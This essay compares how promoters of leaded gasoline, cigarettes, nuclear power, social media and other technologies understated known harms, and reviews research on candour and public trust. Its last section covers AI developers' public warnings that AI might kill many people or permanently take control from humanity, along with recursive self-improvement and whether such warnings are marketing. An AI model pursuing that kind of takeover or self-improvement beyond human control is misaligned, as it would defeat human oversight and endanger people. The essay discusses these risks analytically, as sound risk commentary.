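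The financial cost also came slowly. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million in New Mexico judgments, which was less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit. The states' settlement was much larger, at roughly one month of Meta's revenue, but it came nearly five years after the first disclosures.

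### Grades

| Question | Body image, 2019–21 | Depression and anxiety, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | Documented | Inferred |
| Public statement | Documented | Documented |
| Fear of backlash | Not shown | Inferred |

Zuckerberg received the body image research before he gave Congress a reassuring and incomplete answer. That is good evidence of strategic understatement, even though the research relied on girls' own opinions about what had made them feel worse. The company said it kept the research confidential to allow frank discussion, and no message from the time shows that fear of public reaction shaped what Zuckerberg said.

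The grade for knowledge is lower for depression and anxiety because Project Mercury was a disputed pilot, and nobody has shown that the executives who spoke in public believed its result. Instagram's lawyers clearly changed what Mosseri saw because they feared litigation. But the evidence does not connect that fear to a particular public statement about depression or anxiety, so the grade for backlash is "inferred".

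## How often promoters understated harm

Promoters of four of the seven technologies strategically understated at least one harm. The four are leaded gasoline, cigarettes, nuclear power and social media. The evidence doesn't show that promoters of automation, recombinant DNA or nanotechnology did the same.

A promoter could mislead the public about one harm and be honest about another, so the table lists 16 harms separately. "Yes" in the last column means that documents show the promoter privately knew of or suspected the harm and understated it in public. "Unproven" means that the evidence of private knowledge is indirect, and "No evidence" means that nobody has found any.

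| Harm | Private knowledge | Public statement | Fear of backlash | Strategic understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline: workers | Documented | Documented | Inferred | Yes |
| Leaded gasoline: exhaust | Inferred | Documented | Documented | Unproven |
| Automation: mass unemployment | Not shown | Documented | Inferred | No evidence |
| Automation: particular workers | Inferred | Inferred | Not shown | Unproven |
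| IBM: machine intelligence | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unproven |
| Cigarettes: lung cancer, January 1954 | Inferred | Documented | Documented | Unproven |
| Cigarettes: lung cancer, from the early 1960s | Documented | Documented | Documented | Yes |
| Cigarettes: addiction | Documented | Documented | Inferred | Yes |
| Nuclear power: damage from an accident, US | Documented | Documented | Documented | Yes |
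| Nuclear power: chance of an accident, US | Not shown | Documented | Inferred | No evidence |
| Nuclear power: severe accidents, Japan | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unproven |
| Recombinant DNA | Documented | Documented | Not shown | No, promoters were candid |
| Nanotechnology: self-replicating machines | Not shown | Documented | Documented | No evidence |
| Nanotechnology: nanoparticles | Documented | Documented | Not shown | No, promoters were candid |
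| Social media: body image | Documented | Documented | Not shown | Yes |
| Social media: depression and anxiety | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Unproven |

The weakest "yes" is the one for body image, because Mark Zuckerberg's answer to Congress was true as far as it went.

Five of the 16 harms, or 31 per cent, are marked "yes", compared with 57 per cent of the technologies, so the share depends on how one divides up the cases. Three of the rows concern the same few cigarette companies, and listing more smoking diseases could raise the total without adding a new promoter.

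### Backlash, lawsuits and sales

According to records from the time, fear of backlash was a reason promoters understated two of the five harms, lung cancer (from the early 1960s) and the damage from a reactor accident. For lung cancer, the feared backlash included lawsuits and the loss of the promoters' own sales. Neither of these fears is on record for the other four harms.

The evidence of promoters' motives in the lead-worker and addiction cases comes from years later, and no record shows that promoters feared a backlash over body image.

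Promoters are also on record as fearing a backlash over three harms that nobody has shown they understated: leaded exhaust, lung cancer in January 1954 and self-replicating machines. Someone who sincerely believes a product is safe has good reason to fear a panic about it, so a record of that fear is weak evidence of dishonesty unless another record shows that the writer thought the harm was real.

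### Why four in seven is not a rate

These seven cases can't show how often promoters understated harm, because they are not a random sample of all the technologies whose promoters could have done so, including the ones nobody remembers. Cigarettes and leaded gasoline are notorious partly because their makers misled people, while recombinant DNA is well known because its developers did the opposite.

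The available documents are just as uneven. Lawsuits, leaks and freedom of information requests exposed files from the cigarette companies, Meta and the Atomic Energy Commission, but IBM's files on machine intelligence have had no comparable exposure.

Counting only famous cases can make understatement look much more common than it is. Suppose that promoters understate the harms of 20 out of 100 new technologies. Half of those 20 become famous when the promoters' documents come to light, but only one in 20 of the other 80 does. That makes 10 famous cases with understatement and 4 without, so the rate is 71 per cent among famous cases, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

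More generally, let p be the true rate, a the chance that a case with understatement becomes famous, and b the chance that any other case does. The share of famous cases that involve understatement is then:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If promoters understated harm in 20 per cent of all cases, and understatement doubled a case's chance of becoming famous, a third of famous cases would involve understatement. If it quadrupled that chance, half of them would.

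The same formula can estimate the true rate of understatement from the four in seven. The rate would be 57 per cent if understatement has no effect on fame, 25 per cent if it makes fame four times as likely, and 12 per cent if it makes fame ten times as likely. Nobody knows how much understatement affects fame, and with only seven cases, luck could also have changed the result a good deal.

Secrecy can also make understatement look rarer than it is. In the example, 10 of the 20 promoters who understated a harm never get caught. Someone who checked all 100 technologies for proven cases would find only half of the real ones. Some of the "unproven" entries in the table may be real cases that were never caught.

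### Reviews of known offenders

Two reviews from 2021 cover more industries, but both searched for misconduct. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviews 68 texts about how companies influence science. Seventeen came from database searches, and most of the others came from experts' recommendations and the reference lists of earlier works. Legg coded the texts line by line, and Gilmore coded a fifth of them again as a check.

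The researchers identified 19 strategies, such as paying for research into other causes of a disease, hiding unwelcome results and attacking scientists. All eight industries in the review used at least ten of them. But the researchers included only texts that investigated an industry's attempts to influence science, so they could not have found an industry that made no such attempts. They also dropped banking and tanning because they had too little material on either.

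Legg and colleagues point out that lawsuits affected their results. They found all 19 strategies in the tobacco industry and 18 in chemicals and manufacturing, where litigation had released internal documents. They found only 10 in gambling and 12 in mining and other extractive industries, where it had not. Tobacco companies may have behaved worse than gambling companies, or researchers may have had access to more of their internal documents.

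The review adds evidence on two of the technologies in the table. When Philip Morris's research on nicotine addiction in rats gave unwelcome results, the company ordered the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish the work. In the 1960s the head of the lead industry's trade association told a subcommittee on pollution that "lead causes no public health hazard in America today", although the association had previously suppressed research that contradicted this. His statement is stronger evidence of understatement than any yet found on General Motors and exhaust, but it concerns a different promoter four decades later.

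In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the maker of the herbicide atrazine, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science. They chose these five cases because each was already well documented. They used books, articles and internal papers to list 28 tactics for manufacturing doubt, and recorded which organisations had used or planned to use each one.

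All five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and tried to influence government. Four also suppressed incriminating information, which is the tactic closest to strategic understatement.

Goldberg and Vandenberg suggest using the list to detect new campaigns, but they did not test it on honest organisations, so nobody knows how many of those it would wrongly flag. They acknowledge that some tactics have legitimate uses, and that a health campaigner might hold a one-sided conference without meaning to mislead anyone. They also say that legal discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents, was essential to all five case studies.

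### When the reassurance was right

Defenders of industry object that many feared technologies proved harmless, so people who said not to worry were often right. Two studies can partly test this objection because they selected cases of public alarm rather than cases of known misconduct.

The sociologist Allan Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, used decades of hindsight to judge 31 alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971, including warnings about asbestos, thalidomide, oral contraceptives and the pesticide DDT. The cases came from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, whose team found more than 200 episodes in the news and tried to choose a representative set, though without strict rules.

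Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in the magazine *Resources*. If promoters had denied the danger in every case, they would have been right 42 per cent of the time.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved right more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. There were exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who raised the alarm about DDT as a journalist and a citizen. Hyped warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others.

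The sample includes only cases that reached the news, so it would miss a promoter who hid a harm successfully. Lawless also left out workplace hazards, the kind of harm that leaded gasoline's promoters most clearly understated.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 claims that regulators had overreacted. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and checked each claim against scientific reviews. They accepted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted and scientists could later say with "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the suspected risk was absent.

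| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics ignored other risks of the same thing | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

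The other three false positives were food irradiation, the 1976 American mass vaccination against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. In the swine flu and corn cases, people feared a natural disease, which had no promoter to reassure them.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulators worry too much about false alarms. Their sample came largely from critics who thought the alarms were false, yet nearly a third of the risks were real.

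But four in 88 far underestimates how often reassurances were right. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so people who called the vaccine safe on that point were correct. The case doesn't count as a false positive because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. The 32 uncertain cases may include many more correct reassurances.

The "real risk" category also includes alarms that may have been exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner put acid rain there because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known harm at the time.

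They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list so that others could try. Some of their classifications are open to question. For example, they class BSE and its human form as uncertain, although the British government announced in 1996 that the disease had probably passed to people. Their list credits seven alleged false alarms to Mazur's book, but they accepted none of the seven as a false positive and judged two, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, to be real risks.

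Some defenders of industry go further and accuse people who raise alarms of dishonesty. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* claims that in some cases those raising the alarm "knew or should have known" that the evidence showed no risk. Hansen and Tickner drew 28 of their cases from this review, and judged six of the risks real and two to be false positives.

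Even sincere promoters may be too reassuring on average. Hansen and Tickner cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who argues that people with a stake in a technology typically underestimate its risks. One reason is that they can't identify every hazard and usually assume the ones they miss pose zero risk.

### Searching every company's files

None of these four studies estimates how often promoters understate harm. To do that, researchers would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would cause a scandal, and similar access to every promoter's files. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues could measure errors in transport projects because every project has an estimated cost and a final one, but there is no similar public record of what a company believed.

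American chemical regulation offers a partial model. A company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about new information that one of its chemicals presents a "substantial risk". The rule exists because manufacturers were slow to disclose dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers. Companies have filed more than 20,000 of these reports since 1977, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, but that figure doesn't show how many reports they should have filed and didn't.

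In February 1991 the EPA announced a one-time programme that encouraged companies to search their own files for studies they should have reported (EPA, 1991). Companies had complained that very high fines discouraged them from looking.

To calculate a rate of non-disclosure for a whole industry, the agency would have needed every company to search thoroughly, so that it could compare the missing studies with those reported on time. But the programme was voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out of it. An unreported study also doesn't prove that a company strategically understated harm, because the company might have misread the rule or never told the public anything about the chemical.

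## What understatement did to credibility

The public can't see a promoter's internal records, so a sincere error can damage trust as much as a lie. The British officials who called beef safe were sincere, but the public still felt betrayed in 1996, when it learned that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably passed to people.

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) attributes the public's belief that BSE could not infect humans partly to what officials left out. The government did not conceal the research that made BSE look more dangerous, but it did not tell people that the disease now seemed more likely to infect them. Some officials also said beef was safe without adding that this depended on everyone following the official precautions.

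The meat industry's promoters exaggerated more. *BSE* (Driver, 2000) reports that the inquiry criticised Colin Maclean, a former head of the Meat and Livestock Commission. In 1990 the commission made inaccurate statements suggesting that the precautions had been unnecessary, and its 1995 advertising campaign put exaggeration before accuracy.

### How the reassurances ended

| Reassurance | How long it worked | What broke it | Who lost trust | Whether trust returned |
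|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline is safe to make | Less than two years, to 1924 | Deaths at the factories | Ethyl and its owners | Largely, after the 1926 report |
| Leaded exhaust is harmless | About 40 years, to 1965 | Clair Patterson, a scientist from another field | Ethyl and its scientists | No |
| Nobody has proved that smoking causes cancer | Nearly 20 years with the public, about 40 in court | Medical research, then leaked files and lawsuits | The whole industry | Not by 2001 |
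| American reactors are safe enough | Six to eight years, to 1971–73 | Rival scientists, then release of the hidden study | The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the industry | Partly, decades later |
| Japanese reactors cannot have a severe accident | Until 2011 | An accident | TEPCO, its regulators and the government | Not by 2012 |
| British beef is safe | At least six years, to 1996 | The government's own announcement | The government | Partly, through a new agency |
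| Instagram does little harm to teenagers | Months, to September 2021 | A leak | Meta, which many people already distrusted | No sign of it by 2024 |

The dates are rough because trust usually declined gradually before it collapsed. The table omits recombinant DNA and nanotechnology because their promoters were mostly candid or sincere. It also omits computers because no single event discredited what their makers had said about jobs.

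The two reassurances that lasted longest were about lead in exhaust and cancer from smoking. Both harms took years to appear, and victims could not easily prove the cause, whereas the deaths at Bayway came within days and reporters could count them.

Only the British government announced the bad news itself. It got little credit, probably because the announcement contradicted what it had told people for years.

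Public bodies fared worse as institutions than companies did. Congress abolished the AEC, and Britain gave oversight of food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, while Ethyl, Philip Morris and Meta all stayed in business. Distrust is more damaging to a regulator because it has little to offer except its judgement, whereas a company can survive distrust if people still want its product.

Distrust can also spread beyond the product. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent of them said statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 per cent of that group felt that key information had been missing. These people were explaining their own doubts after the fact, and some may have had other reasons.

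### Beef sales and trust in food

British shoppers went back to beef fairly quickly. In October 2000 the National Farmers' Union said people were eating more of it than before 1996. The union, which had an interest in saying so, credited better hygiene and independent checks. But people may also buy a food again because its price has fallen or they have stopped thinking about the danger.

Most people who know about the new agency now trust it, though the share varies by survey. The Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026), which surveyed 5,898 adults in mid-2025, found that 79 per cent of those with some knowledge of the agency trusted it to do its job. The agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* put the figure at 63 per cent in September 2025. Neither figure shows that people forgave the officials of the 1990s, because the agency did not exist then.

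American nuclear power has recovered more slowly, and its recovery is less certain. Brennan (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, cites polling that shows public support growing, but thinks it still lags behind improvements in the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission had been gone for half a century by then, so many of those polled could not have remembered it.

### Whether understatement paid

Dishonesty probably paid for several of these companies, although people who urge companies to be honest often say it doesn't. General Motors and Standard Oil sold the Ethyl Corporation before the lasting loss of trust, and American cigarette sales kept growing for 27 years after the Frank Statement. Meta's settlement with the states cost about a month's revenue.

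Delay makes a penalty cheaper. At 5 per cent interest, 14 cents grows to about a dollar in 40 years:

0.14 × 1.05^40 ≈ 1

A company that expects to pay a dollar in damages 40 years from now therefore has reason to value that loss at 14 cents. The executives who made the decision may value it at nothing, since most of them will have retired by then.

But a profitable company that misled people may not have profited from doing so. Many of Facebook's users would probably have stayed even if the company had published its research. To tell whether a company gained, we would have to compare its earnings with what it would have earned by being candid, which nobody can observe.

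Candour would have hurt the cigarette companies most, because the smoke itself was dangerous and they had no safe version to sell. TEPCO, by contrast, could have protected its plant against a large tsunami. It would have had to admit that the plant needed protection, and perhaps shut it down for a long time, but that would surely have done it less harm than three meltdowns. The claim that understatement is against a promoter's interests is most convincing when the promoter can fix the danger and an accident would expose it.

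### Why lost trust is hard to recover

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain, because bad news lowers it more than good news raises it. This is known as the asymmetry principle. It is plausible partly because reporters can cover a reactor accident but have nothing to write about in a year of safe operation.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) later qualified the principle with two surveys, which found that people's reactions also depended on how much they already trusted the nuclear or food industry. Someone who trusts an industry may treat bad news as an exception, while someone who distrusts it may treat good news the same way. A good reputation can therefore protect a promoter for a while, and a bad one can persist after the promoter's behaviour has changed.

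*A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005) summarises more than 50 years of research as showing that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest. *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* (Peters, Covello and McCallum, 1997) similarly found in survey data that trust depended on whether people thought a source was expert, open and concerned about them. Promoters usually know more about their technology than anyone else, so the public is more likely to doubt their openness and concern than their expertise.

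Peters and colleagues also found that a source could gain trust by defying a negative stereotype. People expect a company to defend its product, so they learn something about the company when it volunteers a problem. But a survey can show only that trust and these impressions are correlated. People who trust a company for some other reason may be more inclined to call it open.

In October 1999, Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. Two years later, most smokers were unimpressed. A settlement had already forced tobacco companies to open their files, so the admission told people little they could not have learned elsewhere.

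### Breaking the bad news first

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when someone admits a damaging fact before an opponent reveals it. In 1993 Williams and colleagues tested this in a mock trial. Some jurors heard damaging evidence from the defendant's own side, some from the prosecution, and others not at all. Jurors who heard it first from the defence found the defendant more credible and were less likely to convict than those who heard it from the prosecution.

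Companies can also benefit from disclosing their own problems, depending on their reputation. In *Softening the blow* (2013), a company with a poor reputation suffered much less from bad news if it disclosed the problem itself than if someone else did. For a company with a good reputation, who disclosed the problem made no difference. This fits the finding about stereotypes, since people are more surprised by honesty from a company they distrust.

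The tactic can fail if people recognize it as a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Culture may matter as well. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well everywhere. Six pairs are too few to separate the effect of culture from other differences between the crises.

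All this research concerns who reveals a problem that people will hear about anyway. A promoter with a secret can also keep it and hope that nobody ever finds out. Ethyl's owners and the cigarette companies kept damaging facts quiet long enough to make that option attractive.

### The immediate cost of candour

The best evidence on candour about known drawbacks comes from research on vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish. Some participants read vague reassurance about a hypothetical vaccine, for example that its side effects were "acceptable", while others read an open description of its good or bad features.

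People who read an open account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more appealing, without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

It is less clear how much the candour reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, interpret the results as showing that open bad news did barely more damage than vague reassurance. Petersen, quoted in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, argues that open bad news at least gives people a definite reason to hesitate, which a health authority can discuss with them.

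The experiments did not test the confident, specific denials that Ethyl and the cigarette makers often made. Such a denial may work much better than a vague one until someone disproves it. This may explain why those companies succeeded for so long, which seems to conflict with the experiments' results.

The Communication Initiative describes an experiment in April 2021 in which 2,928 British adults read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines. Readers found messages that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties at least as trustworthy as a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website. A second experiment, about nuclear power plants, had similar results.

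### The airline argument

Some people in marketing think a company should not mention danger at all. In the Fortune article *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that "stating a fear about yourself is worse than saying nothing". On this view, even a promise of safety reminds customers that there is something to fear.

Her evidence comes mainly from airline advertising. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s American airlines were following unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, any of which might make a reader think of a crash. Airlines still have to explain safety to passengers, but many now do it with short films and songs.

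The argument has some support from Petersen's experiments, in which people who read about a vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take it. It is also reasonable for advertisements. An airline can leave crashes out of its posters without hiding anything, because everybody knows that planes can crash, but a company that keeps quiet about an internal study hides what the study found.

Gioino's main cautionary example against mentioning danger is Pan Am, which insisted in the 1980s that it was safe and secure while hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Pan Am had been reassuring the public rather than warning it, so its experience is at least as much an argument against overconfidence as against mentioning danger.

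### Whether candour protects trust later

People are less surprised by a bad outcome if the forecast included it. If a company says a product will injure between two and six people in 10,000 and it injures six, the company gave a poor best guess but an honest range. If it had forecast only two, people might conclude that it was incompetent or lying.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 328 British adults in November 2020. Half read a government representative's statement confirming that a new vaccine was 60 per cent effective. The others read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then imagined that, a week later, better research put the figure nearer 40 per cent.

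Both groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had heard the confident statement. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, so a typical person in the cautious group ended up with more trust than about 63 per cent of the confident group. The cautious statement helped even though the true figure lay outside its range too. That statement both admitted uncertainty about the estimate and hedged its promises about lifting restrictions, so the experiment cannot show which part of the wording helped.

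In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a case closer to a failed reassurance. They asked 800 people to read a made-up statement by a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Later evidence overturned the statement. Charlotte Dries told Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that people trusted the authority more if it had communicated and explained its uncertainty at the start.

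The experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues was larger and gave weaker results. In December 2020, 2,165 British residents read a manufacturer's estimate of how well a vaccine worked or how often it caused serious side effects. Some saw a single figure and others saw a range. An update later in the same survey put the true figure at the bad end of the range.

Seeing a range did not make people less willing to be vaccinated at first. After the update, those who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing than those who had seen a single figure. The difference for side effects was similar but not quite statistically significant. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say the update was what they had expected, which supports the idea that candour works by reducing surprise. But the range did little to protect people's opinion of how safe or effective the vaccine was. The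 researchers asked about trust in vaccine manufacturers only at the start, so they did not test whether the update changed that trust.

Admitting uncertainty seems to do little to reduce trust, at least at first. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null effects, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. But an average can hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), the researchers expected people to lose trust when a source expressed doubt about evidence they already believed, and to gain it when the evidence went against their beliefs. Wording also matters. Research cited by Stedtnitz and colleagues found that describing uncertainty in words reduced trust,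 while giving a range of numbers did not.

There is much less evidence that candour protects trust later. Stedtnitz and colleagues call it "very scarce". In their experiment and in Batteux's, the bad news came within a single survey, so people had no time to forget the original caveat or hear a rival's account of it. Both experiments also concerned uncertainty, and a promoter who says "we don't know exactly" admits less than one who says "our product injures people". The historical cases don't provide the missing evidence, because none of the promoters clearly warned the public about a harm that later occurred on a large scale.

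## What AI developers have said about catastrophic risk, 2013 to 2026

Before they had any AI products to sell, the founders of two leading AI companies warned that AI might be catastrophic. In this debate, catastrophic risk usually means the chance that AI will kill a very large number of people or permanently take control away from them.

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei discussed how to reduce catastrophic risk from AI with a small group that included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that a machine much cleverer than people might destroy them. Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did not work in the technology industry at the time. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites the discussion, which has a 62-page record, as evidence that warnings about this risk are sincere. Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence,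 part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten months later he helped to found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

By 2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worked mainly on safety, in a team of two that was soon to be three. He worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley later told *The New Yorker*, in an article Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

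### From the extinction statement to calls for a slowdown

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The same month Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models.

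Two years later Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous". He had changed his mind about a remedy, but he did not withdraw his warnings. Amodei's tone changed too. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) was mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace. But he did not withdraw his warnings either, and wrote that most people still underestimated the risks as well as the benefits. He said he had written so little about the benefits until then partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists.

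The warnings grew louder in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a report in which Anthropic said it thought slowing the technology down to gain time, if anyone could do so effectively, "would likely be a good thing." In September Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council on AI, and Amodei published *We must pace the frontier*, which urged the industry to slow down. His main concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In the extreme form, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each model designs a better successor with little human help.

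The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 stopped their own experiments without waiting for anyone to agree. Unlike Anthropic, they had no investors and no competitor who might permanently overtake them, so the company's condition is understandable. But because of that condition, Anthropic has so far given up little by calling for a slowdown.

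### A worried public and an impatient government

AI companies already face the kind of public that earlier promoters feared. In the poll reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys, each with more negative than positive answers. It includes a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

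Given these figures, a company has reasons both to speak about catastrophic risk and to keep quiet. Talk of extinction could strengthen demands for strict laws. But when most people already think AI is moving too fast, an executive who agrees with them may seem more trustworthy than one who doesn't.

The US government has pressed AI developers to say less about catastrophic risk. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A year later Axios reported that Washington wanted AI executives to talk less about catastrophe. An executive who said less after that might have feared officials rather than the public, but a reaction from officials also counts as backlash if they could impose rules or withdraw contracts.

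### The charge that the warnings are marketing

In September 2026 the Associated Press asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators about the new warnings. They thought Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules while no law set them (AP report, carried by PBS News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

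Alexander describes three versions of the accusation. One is that warning of danger is a form of boasting, since a machine capable of killing everyone must also be able to do a company's accounts. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to protect itself from competition. If people believe that AI is too dangerous for most firms to handle, the government may let only a few large ones build it.

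None of these is absurd. The Atomic Energy Commission needed a frightening estimate of reactor damage in 1965 to persuade Congress to renew the industry's insurance. Anthropic presents safety as part of its identity when it raises money. The cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that offers its shares to the public, mentions the company's commitment to AI safety and responsibility.

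Alexander calls all three versions "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

### Whether outsiders are as worried

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues for the views of outsiders. It covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

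Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Alexander also gives no matching figure for company employees, so the survey shows that many outsiders are worried, but not that they are *just as* worried as employees. Still, it is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger.

He also lists people who left the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, quit Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". All three worked in the industry, so they are not as independent of it as an academic is. Their warnings are still more credible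 than an executive's, because Kokotajlo and Coxon put their own money at risk.

Yann LeCun, who also won the 2018 Turing Award, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried about catastrophic risk. If warning about it were simply good for business, he would have the same reason to do so as Amodei and Altman.

### Whether the leaders always said so

What Amodei said in 2013 cannot have been advertising for Anthropic, which was founded eight years later. His and Altman's early statements are good evidence that both men sincerely thought AI might be catastrophic. The statements also suggest why worried people run AI companies, since someone who expects the technology to be extremely powerful has a reason both to fear it and to want to build it first.

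But what Amodei thought in 2013 doesn't establish how dangerous he thinks Anthropic's present models are, or explain the timing of his warnings. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October, so a critic could see the essay as publicity for the sale. However, outside evaluators later found that the company's research was speeding up during those months, which was a reason for the essay unrelated to shares. A founder's views also aren't necessarily the company's. In Hedley's story about Brockman, if Hedley remembers it correctly, two executives at the same firm wanted different things from the same technology.

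### Whether a plot would be foolish

This is the weakest part of Alexander's reply, because companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies. How foolish the plot would be also depends on its aim. Warning of extinction to win customers does look foolish when nearly three-quarters of Americans already worry about human survival, and the Fortune writer who held up airlines as a model for Amodei thought his frankness was bad for business. Warning of extinction to shape regulation is less foolish, because a large company can afford evaluators, lawyers and licences that would ruin a small one.

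The prospectus is a useful test of the boasting theory, because if danger helped to sell AI, a document written for investors would be the obvious place to emphasise it. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned the risk of extinction only briefly and treated making AI behave well as a fairly ordinary problem. He thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

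That counts against the boasting theory, but it raises the suspicion that the company understated the danger. Amodei told the public in September that the industry ought to slow down, and a month later his company gave investors a milder account. Lawyers write most of a prospectus in standard language, which may explain the tone. The company understated the danger if the people who approved the text thought it was greater than the text implied, and Amodei's essay is some evidence that he did.

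### People who think the danger is overstated

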